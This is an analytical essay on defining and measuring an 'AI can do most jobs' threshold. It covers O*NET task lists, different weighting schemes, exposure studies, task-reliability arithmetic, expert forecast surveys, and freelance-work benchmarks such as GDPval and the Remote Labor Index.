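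O\*NET is slow to list new kinds of work. It added four cybersecurity occupations when it revised its list of titles in release 25.1, and it identified new drone-related tasks for 55 occupations only in release 29.3. If people respond to AI by moving into jobs that it cannot do, a score based on the old list will overstate how much of the economy AI can handle.

Workers take some duties for granted, such as noticing that a customer is confused or that an invoice looks odd, so these duties never appear on task lists. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if task lists do not represent how people do most of their work. Even a complete list would not show whether an AI that can do each task separately can do the whole job.

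The data are also American. Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*, point out that O\*NET cannot show how the content of an occupation varies between countries, or between workers in the same country. A subsistence farmer in Malawi, for example, has little of the machinery and accounts that may take up much of an Iowa farmer's day. "Most jobs" in the US could therefore be very different from most jobs in the world.

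### Occupations, workers or wages?

Suppose that researchers have agreed on a list and on which jobs an AI can do. There are three obvious ways to add up the result:

- **Share of occupations** = occupations the AI can do ÷ all occupations
- **Share of workers** = workers in those occupations ÷ all workers
- **Share of wages** = total wages paid in those occupations ÷ all wages

The last of these is wage-bill weighting, which is roughly what Mann's economic Turing test uses.

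Suppose an economy has 6 million cashiers who each earn $30,000 a year, 2 million software developers who earn $130,000 and 50,000 surgeons who earn $400,000. Its 8.05 million workers earn $460 billion a year, of which cashiers earn $180 billion, developers $260 billion and surgeons $20 billion.

| The AI can do the work of | Occupations | Workers | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers only | 33% | 25% | 57% |
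| Cashiers only | 33% | 75% | 39% |
| Surgeons only | 33% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Cashiers and surgeons | 67% | 75% | 43% |

Suppose a test requires an AI to be able to do half of all jobs. An AI that can do only the developers' job passes if the test weights jobs by money, but fails if it counts occupations or workers. An AI that can do every job except the developers' gets the opposite results, yet both could truthfully be advertised as able to do "most jobs".

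Counting occupations is the hardest method to defend, because the result depends on how finely statisticians divide the work. If they split developers into web, mobile and game developers, the first AI can do three occupations out of five and passes. Real lists differ far more. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used 119 occupations, O\*NET has 1,016 titles and the European Union's ESCO classification has about 3,000.

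Counting workers makes sense for someone worried about lost bargaining power, since it measures how many people an AI could compete with. Counting wages comes closer to measuring how much an AI could earn. But wages can change, including because of AI. If competition from AI halved developers' pay, their share of all wages would fall from 57 to 39 percent, and an AI that had previously passed the test would fail it. A threshold based on wages would therefore have to use wages from a fixed base year.

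All of these methods have the problem that they give the few AI research jobs very little weight. If the imaginary economy also had 500 AI researchers, each earning $1 million a year, they would make up 0.006 percent of workers and 0.1 percent of wages. They would count for a quarter of the occupations, but only because the list is so short. On a list of 1,016 occupations, they would count for about 0.1 percent.

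### Could any human pass?

People who debate definitions of AGI disagree about whether a human could do half of all jobs. One side argues that nobody ever could, so a test that demands it of an AI is a test for superhuman ability. Others reply that an ordinary person could do more than half of jobs, one at a time, with perhaps three weeks of training for each and a command of the local language. Many people work as cashiers, office administrators or assembly-line workers, and these jobs are not that hard to learn.

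Both sides can be right because they count jobs differently. The optimists mean the jobs held by half of all workers, while the sceptics mean half of all occupations. In the imaginary economy, someone who trains as a cashier can do the job that 75 percent of workers have, but that job is only a third of the occupations.

Weighting by wages should favour the sceptics, because jobs that are quick to learn tend to pay badly. A person who could do only those jobs would score lower by wages than by headcount. O\*NET sorts occupations into "job zones" by how much preparation they need. At the time of Eloundou and colleagues' study, there were five zones, ranging from about three months of preparation to four years or more. The median worker earned $30,230 in the lowest zone and $80,980 in the highest.

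Whether the test counts workers or occupations affects what we can conclude when an AI passes. If it counts workers, an AI might pass by doing a large number of undemanding jobs, without any worrying abilities. If it counts occupations, an AI would need to be far more versatile than any person to pass, and it might become dangerous long before then.

### From whole occupations to single tasks

So far the example has assumed that we know which jobs an AI can do. Economists have long tried to estimate how many jobs different kinds of change could affect. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) lists studies that used occupational data to count the jobs that employers could move abroad, people could do from home, or machines could take over.

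The most famous estimate dates from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on O\*NET's descriptions of those occupations, which cover requirements such as manual dexterity and originality, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They counted an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 70 percent, and 47 percent of US workers were in such occupations.

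Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in 2016 with an estimate of about 9 percent. They objected to treating everyone with the same job title as doing the same work, so they used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks.

The number of jobs counted as automatable can depend on whether researchers assess whole occupations or individual workers. Suppose a machine can do 95 percent of the work of 40 clerks who mostly enter data, and 60 percent of the work of 60 clerks who also deal with the public. On average, it can do 74 percent of a clerk's work. If the cut-off is 70 percent, a study of occupations counts all 100 clerks as automatable, while a study of individuals counts only 40.

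Both estimates were forecasts made before modern language models, and neither measures what an AI can do today. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues criticise Frey and Osborne in particular for relying on experts' predictions.

Eloundou and colleagues turned to language models in 2023 and estimated task exposure, which is how far AI could speed up or perform a given task. Human raters, and separately GPT-4, put each task into one of three groups:

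- **No exposure:** a language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- **Direct exposure:** a language model alone could cut the time needed by at least half, with no loss of quality.
- **Exposure with extra software:** a language model could do this only if someone built additional tools around it.

The total depends heavily on how much the third group counts. The human raters' results were as follows:

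| How tasks that need extra software count | Exposed tasks | Occupations with half or more of their tasks exposed | Workers in such occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 15% | 2.3% | 3% |
| Half | 31% | 21.6% | 19% |
| Fully | 47% | 47.3% | 49% |

Counting occupations and counting workers give similar results in these data, because large occupations were about as exposed as small ones. Weighting by wages would make more difference, since better-paid occupations were generally more exposed. The assumption about software makes the most difference, changing the share of workers from 3 percent to 49 percent with the same language model.

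The ratings are also shaky. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 81 percent of tasks when they considered direct exposure alone, but each marked only about 15 percent of tasks as exposed, and two raters who did that at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. The ratings matched better when they took extra software into account and were averaged over whole occupations. The human raters knew a lot about language models but came from a narrow range of occupations. The method also gave barbers a surprisingly high score.

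Most importantly, exposure does not mean autonomy. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for every task, the job is 100 percent exposed, but a human still works half the hours and the AI may be unable to finish any task alone. A finding that half of tasks are exposed therefore doesn't mean that AI is halfway to passing an economic autonomy test.

Some researchers would rather measure broad abilities than count tasks. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, argues that success at one task is poor evidence of what else an AI can do. Computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s but took about 20 more years to reach human level at Go. He recommends measuring abilities such as planning or understanding what other people believe. This is attractive for safety because an AI that is very good at both might be dangerous in many settings, whatever share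 of jobs it can do.

Nobody has turned "most jobs" into a usable number. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues linked 59 kinds of work task to 14 abilities, and those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. They measured how much attention researchers paid to each benchmark rather than how well AI performed on it, because scores from different benchmarks, such as a video game and a translation test, can't be meaningfully added together.

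### Measures based on what people use AI for

Newer measures look at what people ask AI to do. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "observed exposure", which combines O\*NET's tasks, records of how people use its Claude models and the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. It works like this:

1. A task qualifies if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one that a language model could speed up.
2. It counts as covered if people use Claude for it often enough at work.
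3. It gets full weight if Claude does it more or less automatically, and half weight if a person works on it with Claude.
4. The score for an occupation is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time that workers spend on each.

The observed scores are much lower than the theoretical ones. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had jobs that scored zero.

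Some evidence suggests that the new measure tracks something real. The BLS's forecast of an occupation's ten-year growth was 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues showed no such link on their own. But the BLS figure is itself an estimate, and the effect is small. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, and only tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those jobs. Anthropic also cites a well-known study that judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring, though a decade later employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

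Observed exposure probably underestimates what AI can do. For example, Claude could in theory help authorise drug refills, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use it for this, perhaps because of legal constraints. People may also use another company's AI. And because the first step relies on ratings from 2023, a task that raters ruled out then cannot count, even if today's models do it easily.

In its January 2026 report, Anthropic used a version of the index that weighted each task by how often Claude succeeded at it and how important it was to the job. This is closer to what a capability test needs than usage alone, since people often use tools that fail. Anthropic also found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, which makes it harder to infer months of independent work from a list of short tasks.

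A simpler figure from the same project needs more caution. *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the January report, says that the share of jobs in which people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks rose from 36 percent to 49 percent. The 36 percent comes from one report, and the 49 percent pools several. Pooling counts every task that appeared in any of the reports, so the share would probably have risen even if people's habits had not changed.

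For the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also had about 9,700 Claude users estimate what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. This measures autonomy better than asking whether AI saves time. Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

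These respondents are not typical of US workers. About 30 percent worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of US workers. People with at least 15 years of experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their work than people in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. Experienced workers may know about duties that newcomers have not noticed, which would support the worry about tacit work. They may also have harder jobs or overrate their own skill.

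The US Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced four categories of AI exposure for jobs on 27 August 2026, from low to very high (Nordqvist, 2026, *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*). It drew on five outside measures, two of them based on how people use AI. An official source would be convenient for a law, but these categories only compare jobs with one another. If AI became twice as good at every job, plumbers would still be near the bottom and programmers near the top, so the ranking could stay the same while the danger grew.

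An even more basic problem is that usage data can't serve as a warning before a model's release, because nobody outside the company has used it yet. A developer deciding whether to release a new system would have data only on how people used the previous one.

### Would it help to leave out physical work?

Counting only remote or cognitive work simplifies the threshold. Ng gives his AI a job that someone could do from a computer, and OpenAI used O\*NET to choose mostly digital occupations for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work.

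This makes the threshold much easier to reach. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, and that the tasks they can do make up 34 percent of working hours. Physical work as a whole must therefore take up about 45 percent of hours, leaving about 55 percent for everything else. An AI that could do half of the rest would cover only about 27 percent of all work. The effect is more extreme in the imaginary economy. If only developers work remotely, an AI that could do 25 percent of workers' jobs can now do 100 percent of the jobs that count, with no change in its abilities.

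A threshold that counts only non-physical work would be easier to reach and may be a better warning. Robots can do a lot of physical work, mostly in limited settings, but Anthropic finds that they are cost-competitive with humans for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. If a test covers all work and requires the AI to cost no more than a person, an AI with almost no help from robots would have to do about 91 percent of non-physical work to reach half of the total. By then it could probably write malware, run a fraud or do AI research, so there is little reason to delay a safety warning until robots can do physical work cheaply.

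The restriction may not make the threshold clearer. It removes arguments about robots but starts new ones about which work is remote or cognitive. A surgeon's diagnosis is cognitive and the operation is physical, so it is unclear whether surgery counts, or only part of it. Arguing a case in court is cognitive work, but a lawyer usually has to be there in person. O\*NET's categories do not always help. Its activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" includes both a casino cashier who cashes cheques and an online merchant who emails receipts, although only the merchant can work from home.

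"Remote" is a better word than "cognitive" because it is easier to check. An examiner can ask whether an employer has ever had the job done well by someone who never visited the workplace. There is no equivalent question for "cognitive", and nearly every job involves some thinking. A remote-work threshold would still need a fixed list of jobs, a base year for the weights, a limit on cost and a rule for jobs that are only partly remote.

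## Does doing a job's tasks amount to doing the job?

An AI might be able to do every task on a bookkeeper's O\*NET list and still be a bad bookkeeper. It would also have to do the tasks reliably, in the right order, and at a price an employer would pay, and the list would have to be up to date. Exposure scores count tasks, so they cannot show whether these conditions hold.

### Work as a list of tasks

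In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed studying how computers affect work by looking at tasks instead of whole jobs. In their account, computers replace people at routine tasks that follow explicit rules, such as adding up invoices, and make people more productive at tasks such as solving unfamiliar problems. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed this idea into a general model of automation. In this model, a firm makes its product by combining many tasks, and gives each one to labour or to capital (which includes machines and software), whichever is cheaper.

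The rule for any task *i* needs four symbols:

- **w** is the cost of an hour of labour.
- **r** is the cost of an hour of machine time.
- **a(i)** is how many units of task *i* a worker completes in an hour.
- **m(i)** is how many units a machine completes in an hour.

A unit costs w/a(i) if a worker does it and r/m(i) if a machine does it, so the firm uses the machine when r/m(i) is smaller. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour, so each invoice costs $3. An AI that costs $6 an hour and processes four invoices an hour is slower, but each invoice costs $1.50, so the firm uses the AI. If a machine can't do the task, m(i) is zero and the task stays with the clerk however cheap the machine is.

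As machines improve, they take over tasks from people, but they also make the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it and the firm may need more people for the remaining tasks. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks also appear that people do better than machines, at least at first.

The gain from automating some tasks depends on whether more of one task can make up for too little of another. Economists often write this as:

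Y = [(y(1)^ρ + y(2)^ρ + … + y(n)^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, n is the number of tasks, y(i) is the amount of task *i* that gets done, and ρ (rho) describes how interchangeable the tasks are. ρ is 1 if they are perfectly interchangeable and falls without limit as they depend more on one another. Suppose AI increases the amount done a hundredfold for half the tasks and the other half stay the same. Output rises about fiftyfold if ρ is 1, but only about twofold if ρ is −1. If the product needs every task in fixed proportions, output doesn't rise at all. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single fixed value of ρ for human and AI labour, and acknowledges that the real pattern is probably much richer and changes over time.

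### Weak links

Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks that must all succeed, and an AI succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the job is p^20. An AI that is 95 percent reliable at each task completes the job 36 percent of the time, while one that is 99 percent reliable completes it 82 percent of the time.

| Reliability per task | Job of 5 tasks | Job of 20 tasks | Job of 100 tasks |
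|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this kind of arithmetic. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a simplified form of his model, the value of the output is B × q(1) × q(2) × … × q(n), where B is the value if every task is done perfectly and q(i) is the quality of task *i*, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Nobody wants to hire such a drummer, even though being right most of the time would be a good score on many AI benchmarks.

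Because the qualities multiply, doing one task well is worth more when the others are also done well. If an AI does 19 of the 20 tasks and its quality on each rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the same improvement in the twentieth becomes about six times as valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When machines take over some tasks, the worker can concentrate on the rest and may earn more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, exposure scores overstate how many people AI will displace. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, make a related argument that automation raises the return to skill on the remaining tasks. But as the worker's last task becomes more valuable, the incentive to automate it also grows.

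The O-ring model doesn't fit every job. A telephone salesperson who bungles one call in 20 can still make money on the other 19. The model fits better when each step depends on the one before, as when an accountant uses the wrong exchange rate and every figure calculated from it is wrong.

AI success rates are still too low for long chains of tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60 percent of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most such tasks by 2030. Even then, by the simple formula, an AI would complete a job of 20 such tasks only 8 to 54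 percent of the time.

An AI can also have a high average success rate across a job's tasks and still fail at the job more often than not. If a job requires 20 tasks, an AI that always succeeds at 19 of them and succeeds at the twentieth 40 percent of the time has an average of 97 percent, but it completes the job only 40 percent of the time.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, and the result can be very different if they aren't. If an AI is 95 percent reliable at each of 20 tasks but all its failures fall on the same days, it completes the job 95 percent of the time. If no two failures ever fall on the same day, it could fail at exactly one task every day and never complete the job. Both cases produce the same table of success rates for separate tasks, so a jobs test has to have the AI do the whole job.

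### Catching mistakes

People make mistakes at work too, and most keep their jobs because they or their colleagues notice the mistakes in time. An AI's mistakes can also be caught if a person or another AI checks each task. Suppose the checker catches a fraction c of the errors and never rejects good work, and the AI gets one more try at each task where the checker finds an error. The AI's reliability per task then rises from p to p + (1 − p) × c × p. If p is 95 percent and c is 90 percent, reliability per task rises to 99.3 percent, and the chance of completing all 20 tasks rises from 36 to 86 percent. If the checker catches only half of the errors, that chance is 59 percent.

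An AI's ability to notice its own mistakes may matter more than a few extra points of accuracy. But an AI that has misunderstood an instruction may approve its own wrong answer and repeat it on the second try. Some mistakes, such as wiring money to a fraudster, also can't be undone.

A human checker can make even an unreliable AI useful. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that lets AI do several steps in a row and has a worker check only the final result. In one example, a data scientist has to define a business question, find the data, analyse them, draft a report and present it. The AI does the three middle steps, and the data scientist checks only the draft.

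In the same arrangement, with 20 steps at 95 percent reliability each, a worker who checks every step and has the AI redo the bad ones makes about 21 checks on average. A worker who checks only the end product and has the AI start again whenever it is bad makes about three. Checking only the end product saves a lot of work if it is no harder than checking a single step and computing is cheap.

An AI that completes a job only 36 percent of the time would fail any sensible economic autonomy test, but a firm might still use it to replace most of a department and keep a few people to check its work. Workers could therefore lose bargaining power well before any AI passes such a test.

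An AI could also fail a jobs test because it is unreliable and still be dangerous if someone wants to use it to cause harm. A criminal may need a plan to work only once, whereas an employer needs the payroll to be right every month. If a harmful project also has 20 steps and the AI can try it ten times without anyone stopping it, a 36 percent chance of success per attempt becomes a 99 percent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The chance would be lower if a failed attempt alerted the victim.

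### A list that keeps changing

Jobs change as machines take over parts of them. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes one common path, in which AI takes over enough recurring work to save money and people's remaining work shifts towards handling exceptions, checking results and supervising. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects future jobs to be radically different and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

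A threshold defined as "most jobs" has a problem, because the tasks that make up the economy change over time. Suppose the economy of 2020 consists of tasks 1 to 100, all equally important, and an AI can do tasks 1 to 60, so it scores 60 percent. By 2030, tasks 1 to 30 have disappeared and people have started doing tasks 101 to 130, none of which the AI can do. The same AI scores 30 percent on the new list, although it has lost none of its abilities.

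The old list makes more sense for a safety threshold. An AI that could damage a power grid in 2020 could presumably still do so after people had found new jobs. A threshold based on the current list could also keep moving out of reach, which was Shipper's complaint about OpenAI's Charter. Labour economists, by contrast, need to count the new tasks to know whether people will still find work.

New tasks may not go to people for long either. A new kind of machine usually can't do the work it creates, so a factory that buys looms also hires loom mechanics. A sufficiently general AI might learn a new task as quickly as a person could, and then employers would, from the start, give the task to whichever was cheaper. How long people keep an advantage in new work might be a better measure of an AI's generality than the share of existing work it can do.

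The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition uses human performance in 2025 as the baseline but doesn't specify whether occupations invented later count. The AI has to outperform people on only 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. If every job has 20 such tasks, an AI could meet the definition while failing at two tasks in each job, and so be unable to do any job alone.

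### What if the AI costs more than the worker?

Nilsson's employment test has no cost limit, so it would count machines that are too expensive to displace anyone. Later surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, require machines to be cheaper than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's later definition of AGI allows a system to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour, so a system could qualify even if every employer still preferred to hire people.

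Making a system more reliable usually costs money. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) compares partial with full automation, using workers' estimates of how accurate computer-vision tasks need to be. Suppose a system that reads 98 percent of handwritten forms correctly costs $20,000 a year, and one that reads 99.9 percent correctly costs $500,000. A firm may sensibly buy the cheaper one and pay someone to handle the difficult forms, even though full automation is technically possible.

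Whether a threshold should include a cost limit depends on the danger. The limit should be close to the wage if the worry is that workers will lose bargaining power. But a price of ten times an expert's salary offers little protection against someone using AI to design a weapon, since a group that no expert is willing to join might gladly pay it. Costs may also fall. If the cost of running an AI halves every year, a system that costs ten times the wage will match it in a little over three years. For most safety purposes, it would be better to record the cost than to ignore an expensive AI until it becomes cheap.

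### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Experts give very different forecasts depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others were asked when the same would be true of every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted it.

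| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues calculated these dates by fitting a curve to each respondent's estimates, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50 percent. The dates are often called medians, but they aren't the median respondent's answers.

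The gap is hard to justify. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Weak links could explain the gap only if respondents thought of a "task" as short and well defined, and of an occupation as also including duties nobody writes down. Otherwise, a machine that beats a person at each of 20 tasks should also be more likely to get through all 20.

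Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possibilities:

- **Examples:** The occupation group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
- **Disruption:** Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption.
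- **Physical work:** Respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.
- **Adoption:** They may have forecast when employers would use the machines, despite the instruction not to.

The last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the occupation forecast as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the question's wording. Disruption seems a less likely explanation, since respondents would have to expect disruption severe enough to delay automation by about 70 years.

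The date 2116 is also less reliable than it looks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that one large group of respondents gave full automation of occupations almost no chance by 2080 or 2100, while another thought it nearly certain, so the average describes few of them. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for fixed dates up to 50 years ahead, so their part of any later forecast comes from the fitted curve.

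The gap also appears without the curves. Among respondents who gave the number of years until a 50 percent chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Adamczewski pools the two questions and gets 2073, but an average of two inconsistent answers is not necessarily more accurate than either one.

A newer survey gives an earlier date even though it asks about occupations. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) expects it in 2047. Combined, the experts' two answers imply a 50 percent chance by the late 2050s. That is much closer to the older forecast for tasks than to the one for occupations, which suggests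 that asking about occupations isn't enough on its own to produce a date like 2116. The survey's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and requires only 90 percent of tasks, and either difference could make the date earlier. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after a lot of AI progress, so the comparison can't show how much each difference matters.

People may also be more sceptical about their own jobs than about AI in general. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 percent of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. Workers may be counting unwritten duties or physical work, or may not like to think of themselves as replaceable. More than half of the staff at Anthropic, which published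 the survey, expect AI to be able to do that much of their work by 2030.

All of these forecasts may be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected it to be slower and superforecasters had been further off. The 2116 date also depends on how a survey question was worded, so basing a safety policy on it would be a large risk.

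### Would an AI need to do the job as it stands?

The weak-link argument assumes that an AI has to fit into a job designed for a person. A general AI might instead reorganise the work so that some of the hardest tasks are unnecessary. For example, an AI might be bad at running the weekly meeting where sales staff tell the warehouse what to order. If AI agents handled both sales and ordering, they could share a database and nobody would need the meeting. An AI could therefore fail a test of an office manager's job and still run a company that doesn't need an office manager.

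Demirer and colleagues show why a firm might let AI carry out a whole chain of steps even when a person is better at one of them. Handing that step to a person interrupts the chain, because somebody has to check the AI's earlier work and pass the result on. If the AI is nearly as good at the step, the firm saves money by letting it continue. The AI therefore doesn't have to match a human at its weakest step, as long as it is good enough that bringing in a person would cost the firm more than it gains.

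Some evidence suggests that firms already work this way. Using data on the tasks people give Claude, Demirer and colleagues found that AI tends to do consecutive steps, and that it is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. When the steps that suit AI are scattered through a process, AI does a smaller share of the work. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers used business-process documents for some of the analysis and had a language model order the O\*NET tasks for the rest. The results support the idea of chains, but they come from a period when people still checked most of the work, so they don't show that the last human steps will disappear quickly.

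A company can abolish its own meetings, but it can't remove outside bottlenecks such as licensing laws and customers' distrust of machines. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* also describes automation that firms rolled back or redesigned because quality or reliability fell too low. These obstacles would slow the replacement of workers more than they would slow an AI system that ignored the law.

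A business test is more informative than a set of job exams because an AI that runs its own company can choose how to organise the work. The possibility of reorganisation also makes sudden change more likely. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's abilities on individual tasks have improved broadly, with few abrupt jumps. But when reliability per task rises from 90 to 99 percent, the chance of completing a 20-task job rises from 12 to 82 percent. In Demirer and colleagues' model, firms also switch abruptly to having AI do longer chains of tasks once it is good enough. A developer that tested only for whole jobs might see years of failures, followed by passes in many occupations within a few model releases.

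## How well do today's AI systems do paid work?

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed about two in five freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who originally did them. A year earlier, the best AI agent managed one in forty. But when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the same model on its own staff's work that month, the model did not meet the standard for an employee on any task.

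In both tests, an agent received instructions and files, worked alone and handed in a result. It did not have to find a client, agree on a price or collect payment, so a high score does not show that an AI could earn a living as a freelancer.

### Software fixes and office tasks

OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, an early test of this kind, in February 2025. It consists of 1,488 software jobs, priced at $1 million in total, that the company Expensify had posted on the freelancing website Upwork. In some jobs, the model had to write code that passed tests checked by experienced engineers. In the others, it read several freelancers' proposals and had to choose the one the original manager had chosen. The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed jobs worth about $400,000.

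That total makes the model look more employable than it was. More than half of the money was for choosing proposals. A model that picked the right proposal for a $1,000 fix got credit for the full $1,000, although a client would pay that to the person who wrote the fix.

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers much more of the economy. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and identified 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

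Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, then choose the better one or declare a tie. When the test launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74 percent (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties).

These scores are high partly because each task comes with all the relevant information, apart from what the AI can find on the web. Some tasks have also become easier with time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5 percent assume a date that has now passed, so an AI that has to analyse the energy market for the first half of 2025 can look up what happened. A high score also doesn't mean that anyone would pay for the work, because one of two reports can win even if both contain a serious error.

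### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly used projects that clients had paid for. The researchers, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and excluded 21 for reasons such as physical labour, teamwork or results that take time to assess. They hired freelancers in the remaining categories and bought samples of their past work. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 29 hours and $633.

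Three graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The AI's work must also satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does, but the graders forgive small flaws if the freelancer's version has similar ones. The majority decides, and the headline score is the share of projects that pass.

The graders agreed 94 percent of the time at launch, but this is weak evidence that they were reliable, because they rejected nearly everything. Two people who each approved 3 percent of the work at random would agree about as often. More reassuringly, the researchers rechecked every AI success, and when two researchers regraded 50 random projects, they found no AI work that the graders had wrongly rejected.

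Grading will get harder as AI improves. Graders spent about 11 minutes on an average project. That is plenty of time to notice that a video lasts 8 seconds instead of the 8 minutes the client wanted, but it may not be enough to notice one wrong measurement in an otherwise professional floor plan.

The best score has risen quickly, according to figures from Mazeika and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

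| Date | Best agent | Projects that passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Fable 5.2 is well ahead of the other models in Anthropic's comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent.

Some of the rise comes from giving agents more time, better tools and feedback. At launch, some agents had only an hour per project and little of the software a designer would use. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when needed. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

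But better conditions alone did not produce high scores. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4 percent even after the researchers extended the time limit and installed more software. Scores also differed widely between models tested at the same time. In the July results, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times the others' budget, because it costs more to run.

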